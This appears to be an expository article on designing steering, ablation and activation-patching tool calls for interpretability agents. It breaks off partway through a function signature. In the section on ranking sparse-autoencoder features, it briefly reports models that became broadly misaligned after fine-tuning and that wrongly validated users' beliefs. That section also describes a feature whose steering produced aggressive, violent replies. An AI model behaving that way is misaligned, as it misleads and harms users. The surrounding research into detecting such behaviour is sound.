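# Designing steering, ablation and patching calls for automated interpretability agents

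## What an intervention call is and what it acts on

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers it computes along the way. In much of this work, a researcher changes some of those numbers while a language model is running, observes how the output changes, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. This takes a lot of skilled time, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes human expertise as the bottleneck. Researchers have therefore started to give the job to another language model.

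The *agent* is the language model that plans the experiments and interprets their results, and the *target model* is the model it studies. Earlier automated systems gave a language model a fixed set of measurements and asked for an explanation in one pass, whereas an agent (MAIA was an early one) chooses its own next experiment. It does this through tool calls, which are functions that it invokes by name and other software carries out. An *intervention call* is a tool call that changes the target model's internal numbers during a run and returns a result. Researchers have given such calls to agents that audit models for hidden behaviours and to agents that try to explain what particular parts of a model do.

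### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts run interventions, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

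A stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a weight for that token and for each earlier one,

$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $q$ and $k$ are two short vectors that the head derives from the tokens' current states, $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then brings over a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the token's current vector, the $W$s and $b$s are learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The individual entries of $\sigma(W_1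 h + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons.

Heads and MLPs don't overwrite the token's vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total the name *residual stream*, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum. In shortened notation, and leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

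$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attn}_k + \text{mlp}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. This sum is a large part of why interventions are practical at all. Each component's output is a separate term, so code can delete a term, swap it for another or add a new one, and then let the remaining layers run as usual. Information that enters the stream also stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a change at layer 10 is available to every layer after it.

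An *activation* is the set of numbers that a part of the model outputs for a given token in a given input. For example, the same attention head has different activations at "France" in one prompt and at "Italy" in another.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

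The software around the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from these probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A hundred-token reply therefore takes a hundred runs, and whoever writes an intervention has to decide whether it applies in all of them.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Heads and MLPs are explicit parts of the architecture. Concepts are harder to find because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly as a geometric structure among the possible activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In most experiments, a feature is a direction, meaning a vector that is present in the activation in some amount. The amount on a given token is the feature's strength.

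The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the target model's activations. Its encoder takes an activation $h$ and produces a long list of strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, so that

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ the error that the features fail to capture. In the standard version, training minimises $\|\varepsilon\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises total strength (which pushes most strengths to zero), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

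Features get their labels after this training, typically from an automated pipeline that collects the passages on which a feature is strongest and infers what they have in common. So a label like "government regulation" describes the text on which the feature is active. Only an intervention can show whether the target model talks about regulation when somebody turns the feature up. A positive result has limits too. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this doesn't show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

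Most intervention calls perform one of four operations:

- *Steering* adds a chosen direction, times a coefficient, to the activations.
- *Clamping* sets a feature's strength to a fixed value, whatever the input.
- *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input.
- *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in a run on another prompt, the *counterfactual prompt*, which differs from the first in the property under test.

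### What a tool call consists of

A language model only outputs text, so it can't run an experiment by itself. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes a workaround in which the model emits a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments. Outside code runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another request or stops.

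The model receives a short definition of the function before calling it, and never receives the function's code. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool with a name (`get_weather`), a one-sentence description, and one required argument, `location`, described as "City and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA".

Intervention calls have the same parts, but their wording matters more. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent a function called `run_patching`. The agent supplies a list of source prompts, a list of counterfactual prompts, a token position in each, and the layers and heads to patch (writing `None` in place of a head selects that layer's MLP). It can also name tokens whose probabilities it wants to track. The code does the patching and returns a string that reports how the probabilities changed. The function's description includes a worked example with capital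 cities and guidance on interpreting the result. If the patch lowers the probability of the correct token, the component was helping to produce it.

The wording of the same description makes the direction of the patch easy to misread. It says that the function replaces activations from the source prompt with counterfactual ones, so the source run receives the new value. But it then describes the source position as the place "to patch FROM" and the counterfactual position as the place "to patch TO", which a reader could take to mean the opposite. Lincroft and colleagues add to the confusion by using "source" for the prompt that *supplies* the activation. A human user would check the code. An agent that has only the description can't, and if it gets the direction wrong, it will draw a confident conclusion about the wrong prompt. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends unambiguous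 parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. By that standard, names like `recipient_prompts` and `donor_prompts` would be safer here.

### Changing the input, reading an activation, writing an activation

Some of an interpretability agent's tools do not intervene. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent tries to discover a target model's hidden behaviour, includes tools of all three kinds.

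Their basic tool, `sample`, lets the agent change the input by writing a message, and returns the reply. One variant also lets the agent write the first words of the reply. Both change the target model's activations, but only in ways that text can produce.

A second tool, `get_fixed_prompt_sae_features`, reads activations without changing the target model's computation. It takes no arguments and returns the labels of features that were active on 50 prompts the designers had chosen in advance, after some filtering.

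Only the third tool, `sample_with_steering_vector`, is an intervention call, because it changes the target model's activations. The agent sends a message, the code adds a direction to the activations while the model generates its answer, and the agent gets back both a steered reply and a normal one.

Some tools are borderline cases. The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) has one function that retrieves stored samples of steered text and another, with a limited budget, that generates new ones. The text may look the same in both cases, but the stored samples come from somebody else's experiment, and the agent can't use them to test an idea it has just had.

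Reading an activation takes less compute than writing to it and disturbs nothing, but writing is still useful because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the reading differs a little from the effect of the write. They took a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and read the state at the token "Tower" after layer 20, by applying the model's final matrix early and looking at which words scored highest. "France" came first and "Paris" only third. They then copied that state into the same layer of a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone who had only the reading might well have concluded that the state stood for the country, but copying it was enough to change the predicted city.

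A write to a model's activations can be very small. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software library for such experiments, includes an example that takes three lines of code. On the prompt "The truth is the", the code sets three neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token, and the model produces "lie" rather than "truth". A write can also put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. This makes it a powerful test, but the resulting behaviour may be an artefact of the intervention.

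### How the design limits the agent

The agent never sees the activations themselves, and could do little with them if it did. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per token at each layer has 64 million numbers in its residual stream for a 100-token prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits a tool's response to 25,000 tokens by default. The agent therefore always gets a summary, which the tool's designer has chosen.

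The arguments limit which experiments the agent can run. The AuditBench steering tool fixes the layer, direction and coefficient, so the agent can vary only the conversation. If it suspects that a reply is odd only because the steering was too strong, it can't try a smaller coefficient. The return value limits what the agent can learn from each experiment. The same tool returns text, so if steering makes a revealing word much more likely, but still too unlikely to appear in a single reply, the agent sees no effect.

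A good call doesn't necessarily expose everything. Sheshadri and colleagues found raw activation readings too long and noisy for an agent to use directly, and had to filter them in several stages. Anthropic likewise warns that too many tools, or overlapping ones, can distract an agent from efficient strategies. Each added argument gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, but the agent can't run experiments that need an argument the designer left out.

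### A toy model

The effect of a call is easiest to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that a model's final residual-stream state is just two numbers, $(a, b)$, and that its vocabulary is just two words, with

$$\text{logit(Paris)} = a, \qquad \text{logit(Rome)} = b.$$

The *logit difference* is the score for one candidate token minus the score for another, here $a - b$. With only two words, the softmax simplifies so that the probability of "Paris" depends on this difference alone:

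$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Two prompts are enough:

| Prompt | Final state $(a, b)$ | Logit difference | $p(\text{Paris})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | (4, 1) | 3 | about 95% |
| "The capital of Italy is" | (1, 4) | −3 | about 5% |

Even with nobody intervening, then, sampling gives the wrong capital about one time in twenty.

The change of sign between the two prompts has a counterpart in real experiments. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, uses an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is large and positive on that prompt and turns negative when the experimenter swaps the names. In the toy model, only the logits come after the final state, whereas in a real model many later layers can amplify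 a change, have no response to it or compensate for it.

### The five parts of a call

An intervention call, on the toy model or a real one, has a target, an operation, a strength, a return value and a form of access. The designer settles each of these or leaves it to the agent, and two of the calls above divide the choices quite differently:

| Part | What it determines | Haklay and colleagues' `run_patching` | Sheshadri and colleagues' `sample_with_steering_vector` |
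|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Where in the model the change happens | The agent picks the layer, the head or MLP, and the token position | The designers fixed one layer and all token positions |
| Operation | What the code does to the activation | Replaces it with the value from a counterfactual prompt | Adds a direction that the designers computed |
| Strength | How large the change is | No argument; it depends on the counterfactual prompt that the agent writes | The designers fixed the coefficient |
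| Return value | What the agent gets to read | Changes in token probabilities | One normal and one steered reply |
| Form of access | Whether the agent fills in a ready-made function or writes its own code | Ready-made function | Ready-made function |

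## Naming the target: layer, component, feature and token position

The target of an intervention call consists of a place in the network, such as the output of layer 20, and one or more tokens. A mistake in either rarely produces an error message. Instead, the code changes the wrong part of the model and returns a normal-looking number, which the agent interprets as if the code had changed the intended part.

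### Addresses for layers and components

The agent built by Haklay and colleagues names each component with a `(layer, head)` pair, so `(9, 6)` is head 6 in layer 9 and `(9, None)` is that layer's MLP. These pairs are short and hard to get wrong, but they can't specify a single neuron, an SAE feature or the residual stream.

A module path identifies a component by the chain of names that leads to it in the model's code. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons so that "truth" became "lie", the path was `lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, followed by `.input[:, -1, neurons]`, where `-1` means the last token and `neurons` is the list 394, 5490, 8929. The neurons are the input of `down_proj` because it is the matrix that turns neuron activations into the MLP's output. An agent that typed `.output` with index 394 instead would get no error, but it would overwrite one entry of the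 vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream rather than a neuron.

Paths also differ between models. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, 2025). Updates can also change what a path returns. In version 4.54 of HuggingFace's transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers began returning the activations themselves instead of a tuple containing them, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. Code that took the first item of the tuple would now take the first prompt in the batch. Dumas's software library, *nnterp*, gives components the same names across 16 architecture families, so an agent can write `model.layers_output[5]` for any of them. When loading a model, the library checks that activations have the expected shapes and that interventions change the output.

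Interventions on weights need more care than interventions on activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), another interpretability toolkit, uses standardised names for activations but allows weight edits only for architectures in an explicit registry, because guessing a weight's location from its name is unreliable.

Even a layer number can be off by one. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, calls its access points "hooks". Its `hook_resid_pre` at layer 20 is the residual stream *before* that layer, which is the same as `hook_resid_post` at layer 19. Both conventions appear on Neuronpedia, a website where people browse and steer SAE features. The code example in Neuronpedia's *Steering* adds a custom vector before layer 20, while the site's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B read the stream after a layer. A tool that accepts `layer=20` should therefore specify whether this refers to the residual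 stream before or after the layer.

### Why a feature index needs its SAE

A feature index is a place in one SAE's list of features. Each SAE learns its own list during training, in no particular order, so the same number in another SAE refers to something unrelated. Neuronpedia lists a feature that promotes the word "position" in several SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. It is number 1901 in the SAE for layer 0, number 6687 in the one for layer 13 and number 12060 in the one for layer 33. Each of these SAEs has 16,384 features, so all three numbers are valid in any of them. An agent that mixes them up will steer with an arbitrary feature and still get a fluent answer back.

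One layer can have several SAEs of different sizes, trained on different parts of the layer, so the layer alone isn't enough either. The full identifier in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* therefore has three parts, `[MODEL_ID]@[SAE_ID]:[FEATURE_INDEX]`. In a steering request, the SAE's name goes in a field called `layer`, with values like `20-gemmascope-res-16k`, which means layer 20, the GemmaScope collection, the residual stream and about 16,000 features. Because of the field's name, an agent could easily enter just `20`, which doesn't identify the SAE.

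*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a library for tracing which features led to an output, uses a shorter address. Its dictionaries are transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input, and the user chooses them once, when loading the model. After that, `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)` sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at token 3. The agent has less to type, and the short address works well as long as every index the agent sees comes from the dictionaries the designer loaded.

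An intervention can also be applied at a different layer from the one the feature was learned on. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 with features from an SAE trained on layer 50, because the results were better at layer 33. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction from layer 50 can have an effect at layer 33, but it may not represent the same concept there. A call that allows this needs two layer arguments, one for looking up the feature and one for applying the intervention.

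### Choosing the layer

Steering somewhere in the middle third of the network is a common rule of thumb that often works but can fail badly. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards six personality traits and attitudes. For each layer, they steered with the average difference between activations on answers that match the trait and answers that don't, then measured the probability of the matching answer. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness, early layers had almost no effect, layer 15 helped, and some other layers made the result worse than no steering. For the same trait in Qwen2.5-3B, steering layers 21 to 23 gave 51.58%, while steering layers 33 to 35, close to the end of the model, gave 84.86%. The choice of layer hardly mattered in Qwen2.5-7B, where every method of picking a single layer, including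 at random, averaged within a percentage point of the unsteered model's 85.24% over the six tasks.

Trying every layer costs a lot of runs, and trying every combination of several layers is hopeless, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for a score that they could compute without steering. For each pair of examples, they take the difference between the two activations at a layer (after rescaling), and treat these differences as a cloud of points $\Delta_l$. The layer's score is the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the points:

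$$s_l = \sum_{e \in \text{MST}(\Delta_l)} w(e),$$

where $w(e)$ is the length of one link in the tree. They then steer the layers with the highest scores. This beat LayerNavigator, an earlier scoring method, in 10 of 15 comparisons, but that count takes the better of two versions of the score each time. The versions can disagree a lot. With three layers in Qwen2.5-3B, one version averaged 61.07%, below the unsteered 64.26%, and the other averaged 79.71%. Somebody who has to choose between them still has to steer the model and look. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a method from Nelwan and Wicaksono's *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), which learns from test runs on candidate layers. The complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes with it and 8.4 minutes with the tree score. For a designer who sets up a tool once, that difference is trivial.

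The best layer for a behaviour on average may not be the best for a given prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured steerability on 13 datasets by steering at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and taking the slope of a line fitted to the change in preference for the desired answer. The best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in a 32-layer Llama model and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer Qwen model. Using each input's best layer raised steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. These figures are upper bounds, because the best of many measurements on one input will look good partly by luck. But layers chosen by a small network trained to predict the best layer from the prompt also did consistently better than a fixed layer, so at least some of the variation is real.

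For steering, there is a fairly strong case for fixing the layer in advance rather than letting the agent choose it. The designer can sweep the layers beforehand on behaviours with known answers, and the agent can then use its calls to study the target model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did something like this when they fixed their auditing tool at layer 40. If an agent instead tries 30 layers itself and reports the most striking result, it will usually find one by chance. Human researchers have the same problem. In the work on resistance to steering, the experimenters ran Gemma-2-27B at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more of the behaviour under study. They acknowledge that choosing layers by favourable outcomes could introduce bias.

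Patching is different because the agent is often trying to find the layer. `run_patching` accepts a list of components, so an agent can test all the layers in one call and compare the results. A steering tool could also offer a sweep that always returns results for every layer it tried, and use a default layer for ordinary calls.

### Choosing the tokens

Nguyen and colleagues write the steering operation with the positions as an explicit set $\mathcal{T}$:

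$$a'_{l,t} = a_{l,t} + \alpha v_l, \qquad t \in \mathcal{T},$$

where $v_l$ is the direction for layer $l$ and $\alpha$ is the strength. The set can contain one token, all the prompt's tokens, or the generated tokens as well. Changing the prompt's tokens alters what later tokens can retrieve from the question through attention, whereas changing only the generated tokens leaves the model's processing of the question intact.

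"The last token" is ambiguous during generation. Gadgil and colleagues define it as the last token of the *current* text, which moves forward each time the model adds a token. If the code intervenes at position −1 on every forward pass, it changes the last prompt token and then each new token. If it intervenes only on the first pass, it changes the last prompt token and affects the rest of the reply only indirectly. The tool's description has to specify whether the intervention applies on every pass or only the first.

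Most steering methods that cover several tokens use the same strength on all of them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared this with what an ordinary instruction does. They had a model write a reply under an instruction such as one to be sycophantic, ran the same reply again without the instruction, and subtracted the activations token by token. In Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16, the difference was large on some tokens and close to zero on others. They then trained a steering method that computes a separate strength for each token,

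$$a'_t = a_t + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(a_t \cdot w + b)\,v,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. The catch for an agent is that $w$ and $b$ need training for each behaviour, which is a lot of work for a direction that the agent may want to test only once.

Designers need to decide separately whether an intervention applies to the start-of-text token, which many models place before the prompt. Attention heads often put much of their attention weight on this token, so Haklay and colleagues leave it out when they report attention patterns. Neuronpedia has a separate setting for whether to steer such special tokens.

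### A misaligned patch

Patching needs a position in each of two prompts, and the example in the description of `run_patching` shows how easily these go wrong. The source prompt is "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is", and the counterfactual prompt is "The capital city of Austria is Vienna. The capital city of Germany is". The example sets both positions to 10, with comments that label them "Italy" and "Germany". With one token per word and one for the full stop, the second sentence actually looks like this:

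| Source token | Counterfactual token | Index without a start token | Index with a start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | 8 | 9 |
| capital | capital | 9 | 10 |
| city | city | 10 | 11 |
| of | of | 11 | 12 |
| Italy | Germany | 12 | 13 |
| is | is | 13 | 14 |

Index 10 is "city", or "capital" if the model adds a start token, as the code specifies with `prepend_bos=True`. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at index 10 can't contain information about Italy or Germany. The patch replaces information about France and Paris with information about Austria and Vienna. If the probability of "Rome" then stays the same, the guidance in the description lists two possible explanations, that either the component has no influence on the answer or both activations contain the same relevant information. Neither covers a patch at the wrong token,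 so the agent would probably conclude that the component doesn't carry the country's identity.

Matching positions is harder when prompts differ in length. If the counterfactual prompt began with South Korea and Seoul instead of Austria and Vienna, it would be one token longer, and "Germany" would move to index 13 while "Italy" stayed at 12 in the other prompt. The agent would then have to match tokens by their role in the sentence and pass `run_patching` a different index for each prompt. If the name under test has several tokens, the last one is usually the right choice, because the model hasn't processed the whole name before that point. Counting from the end also helps, because the country is at −2 in all of these prompts, with or without a start token.

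Haklay and colleagues gave their agent a helper, `get_token_indices_in_prompt`, which takes a list of prompts and returns each token with its index. They tell the agent to use it before the other tools. But the helper's example lists "Hello" at 0 and " world" at 1, with no start token. If the real output had that format while the model ran with a start token, every index the agent copied would point one token too early. A safer helper would print the exact token sequence the model receives.

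The intervention call should also return the edited tokens, for example "replaced ' city' (10) with ' city' (10)", so that an agent that meant to patch "Italy" would notice the mistake immediately. The call should reject lists of prompts and positions that differ in length. A sample call in the agent's instructions has five prompts but only four positions, and code that pairs the lists with Python's `zip` would drop the fifth prompt without a warning.

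### Finding a feature worth changing

Heads and MLPs are few enough to test one by one, but an SAE can have millions of features, so the agent needs a shortlist. It can search the feature labels or look up which features are most active on a prompt, which Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* can report for each token. But as Hanna and colleagues note, not all active features affect the model's behaviour, and checking by ablation takes a separate run per feature.

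*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) ranks features by an estimate of their causal effect, using only one model. OpenAI's previous method compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning, picked the features whose activation had changed most, and steered with each of them. That method needs two closely related models, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

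It starts from a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows the behaviour. Let $L$ be the model's loss on $C$, which is higher when $C$ is less probable. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts. If feature $i$ helped to cause $C$, then resetting the activation along $d_i$ to its average value should raise the loss:

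$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L^{\text{reset}}_{i,t} - L,$$

where $L^{\text{reset}}_{i,t}$ is the loss on $C$ after that reset at token $t$.

Computing this exactly takes one run per feature, and their SAE typically has two million features. They therefore approximate it with the gradient $g_t$, which measures how fast the loss changes as the activation changes:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

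A single gradient computation is enough to score all the features. If one feature is 10 units above its average with a gradient of −0.01, and another is 4 units above its average with a gradient of −0.2, their scores are 0.1 and 0.8. Ranking by activation would put the first feature on top, even though removing it would change the loss much less than removing the second.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the same quantity for a completion $C'$ that answers the same prompt without the behaviour, and average the difference over many such pairs. The subtraction removes features that support any answer to the prompt. The estimate is accurate only where the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and the average activation, so it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. They also recommend using completions the model itself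 produced, so an agent should avoid feeding in replies it wrote on the model's behalf.

They tested the ranking by steering. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they took the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference, steered with each feature, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could reduce the behaviour in the affected model or produce it in a separate, well-behaved one, and the average effect was larger.

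The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it also produced the behaviour more strongly than any other feature in either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 summarised the texts that most activate this feature as long-form political argument, but replies steered with it were provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. An agent searching the labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would have had little reason to try it.

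## Ablation and patching: removing or replacing an activation

Once the agent has chosen a target, the code must write a value there, because later layers require a vector from every component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Every ablation is therefore a replacement, and its result depends on the value the code writes.

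### Four replacement values

Let $c(x)$ be the component's output at the target token on prompt $x$. The code overwrites it with a value $v$, which is one of the following:

$$v_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i), \qquad v_{\text{resample}} = c(x_r), \qquad v_{\text{patch}} = c(x')$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are reference prompts, $x_r$ is an unrelated prompt drawn at random, and $x'$ is a counterfactual prompt. Resample ablation and activation patching run the same code and differ only in how the other prompt is chosen. Papers often don't distinguish the two. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "resample ablation" as another name for patching.

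In the toy model, suppose one component writes $a$ and the prompt is the one about France, with final state (4, 1). The reference set for the mean contains both prompts, and the Italy prompt is both the random draw and the counterfactual.

| Operation | What the agent supplies besides the target | New $a$ | Logit difference | $p(\text{Paris})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| Zero ablation | Nothing | 0 | −1 | 27% |
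| Mean ablation | A set of reference prompts | 2.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Resample ablation | A pool of prompts to draw from | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Activation patching | A counterfactual prompt and a token position in it | 1 | 0 | 50% |

An agent that asked to "remove" this component could conclude that the model now ranks Rome above Paris, still ranks Paris above Rome, or scores the two about equally.

### Why the removals disagree

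*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation from that average on the current prompt. In the toy model, $a = 4$ is an average of 2.5 plus a deviation of 1.5. Zero ablation removes both parts and lowers the logit difference by 4, while mean ablation removes only the deviation and lowers it by 1.5. The Italy value has a deviation of −1.5, so patching it in lowers the logit difference by 3.

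The average part can be large but irrelevant to the question. If the toy model added 10 to both logits on every prompt, its probabilities wouldn't change. Mean ablation and patching would give the same logit differences as before, but zero ablation would give −11 instead of −1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model in this sense. Zero ablation can even reverse a component's apparent role. On the original Italy prompt, setting $a$ to 0 moves the logit difference from −3 to −4, which makes the correct answer, "Rome", more likely.

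Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. For a pair of prompts, let $m$ be the midpoint between the component's two values and $\Delta$ the counterfactual value minus the clean one. Writing the value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where +1 is the untouched value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the counterfactual value. In the toy model, $m = 2.5$ and $\Delta = -3$, so the mean has a dose of 0, the Italy value −1 and zero −1.67. Zero ablation therefore overshoots the counterfactual. Because $\Delta$ is in the denominator, a pair of prompts on which the component hardly differs can get an enormous dose from the same zero. With zero, mean or random replacement, the data sets the dose and the experimenter doesn't.

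Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems reduced performance by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. An agent would also do well to run this comparison with random heads.

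The choice of replacement value matters much more when an experiment keeps a few components and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three kinds of ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when used to remove the identified components. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resampling. Zero ablation scored highest because it also deleted the components that normally push against the answer, not because of the circuit itself.

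An `ablate` tool with no argument for the replacement value would hide all of this from the agent. The call should state the value, and the result should repeat it. *graphpatch a python library for activation patching* puts the value in the operation's name, `ZeroPatch`. Its example sets Llama's output logit for the token "Paris" to zero, and the model writes that the Eiffel Tower is "in the heart of the French capital". Setting a logit to zero doesn't rule the token out, because it still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax. This is why "Paris" keeps a probability of 27% in the toy model. The example presumably works on Llama because other tokens have logits well above zero.

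The record of a mean ablation also needs to include the reference set. If every reference prompt were about France, the average of $a$ would be 4, and the component would appear to do nothing when ablated.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Their example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating an activation has an effect if the model uses it for anything, including representing that the text is in English. Patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language. Patching also tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

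### Necessary or sufficient

Call the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour under study the clean prompt. An experimenter can copy an activation from the counterfactual run into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks, which researchers call noising. Or they can copy an activation from the clean run into the counterfactual run and see whether the behaviour comes back, which is denoising. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use denoising and divide the effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs. With $\text{LD}$ for the logit difference, and the same scaling applied to noising, the two effects are

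$$N = \frac{\text{LD}(x) - \text{LD}(x;\, c \leftarrow c(x'))}{\text{LD}(x) - \text{LD}(x')}, \qquad D = \frac{\text{LD}(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)) - \text{LD}(x')}{\text{LD}(x) - \text{LD}(x')}.$$

An $N$ of 1 means the patch removes the whole difference between the prompts, and a $D$ of 1 means it restores the whole difference. Patching $a$ in the toy model gives 0.5 for both, because the final scores depend on $a$ and $b$ separately.

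Real components often combine their inputs, and then the two directions can give opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that reads two others, A and B:

| What C needs in order to produce the answer | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the answer | Has no effect |
| Either A or B | Has no effect | Restores the answer |

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary when everything else stays clean, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else stays counterfactual. A null result in either direction is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. For example, a patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt can leave the output unchanged even if the patched activation held half of the relevant information, so Lincroft and colleagues are too quick to conclude from such a result that the information was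 somewhere else.

Restoring a component can also be sufficient to recover the answer even if that component computes only a small part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score for "Prize". If the counterfactual prompts consist of random words, restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, because the saved value reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring only the head's output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds both the head and the neuron.

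When both prompts are ordinary, either one can count as clean. If the code copies the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run, a rise in "Paris" shows that the new activation was sufficient for that answer, and a fall in "Rome" shows that the old activation was necessary for "Rome". So an agent should say which answer an activation is necessary or sufficient for. The patching tool in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score replies, has an explicit mode for the direction, so the user at least has to choose one.

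### What `run_patching` accepts and returns

The function that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent has this signature, with the type labels left out:

```
run_patching(source_prompts, counterfactual_prompts,
             token_positions_source, token_positions_counterfactual,
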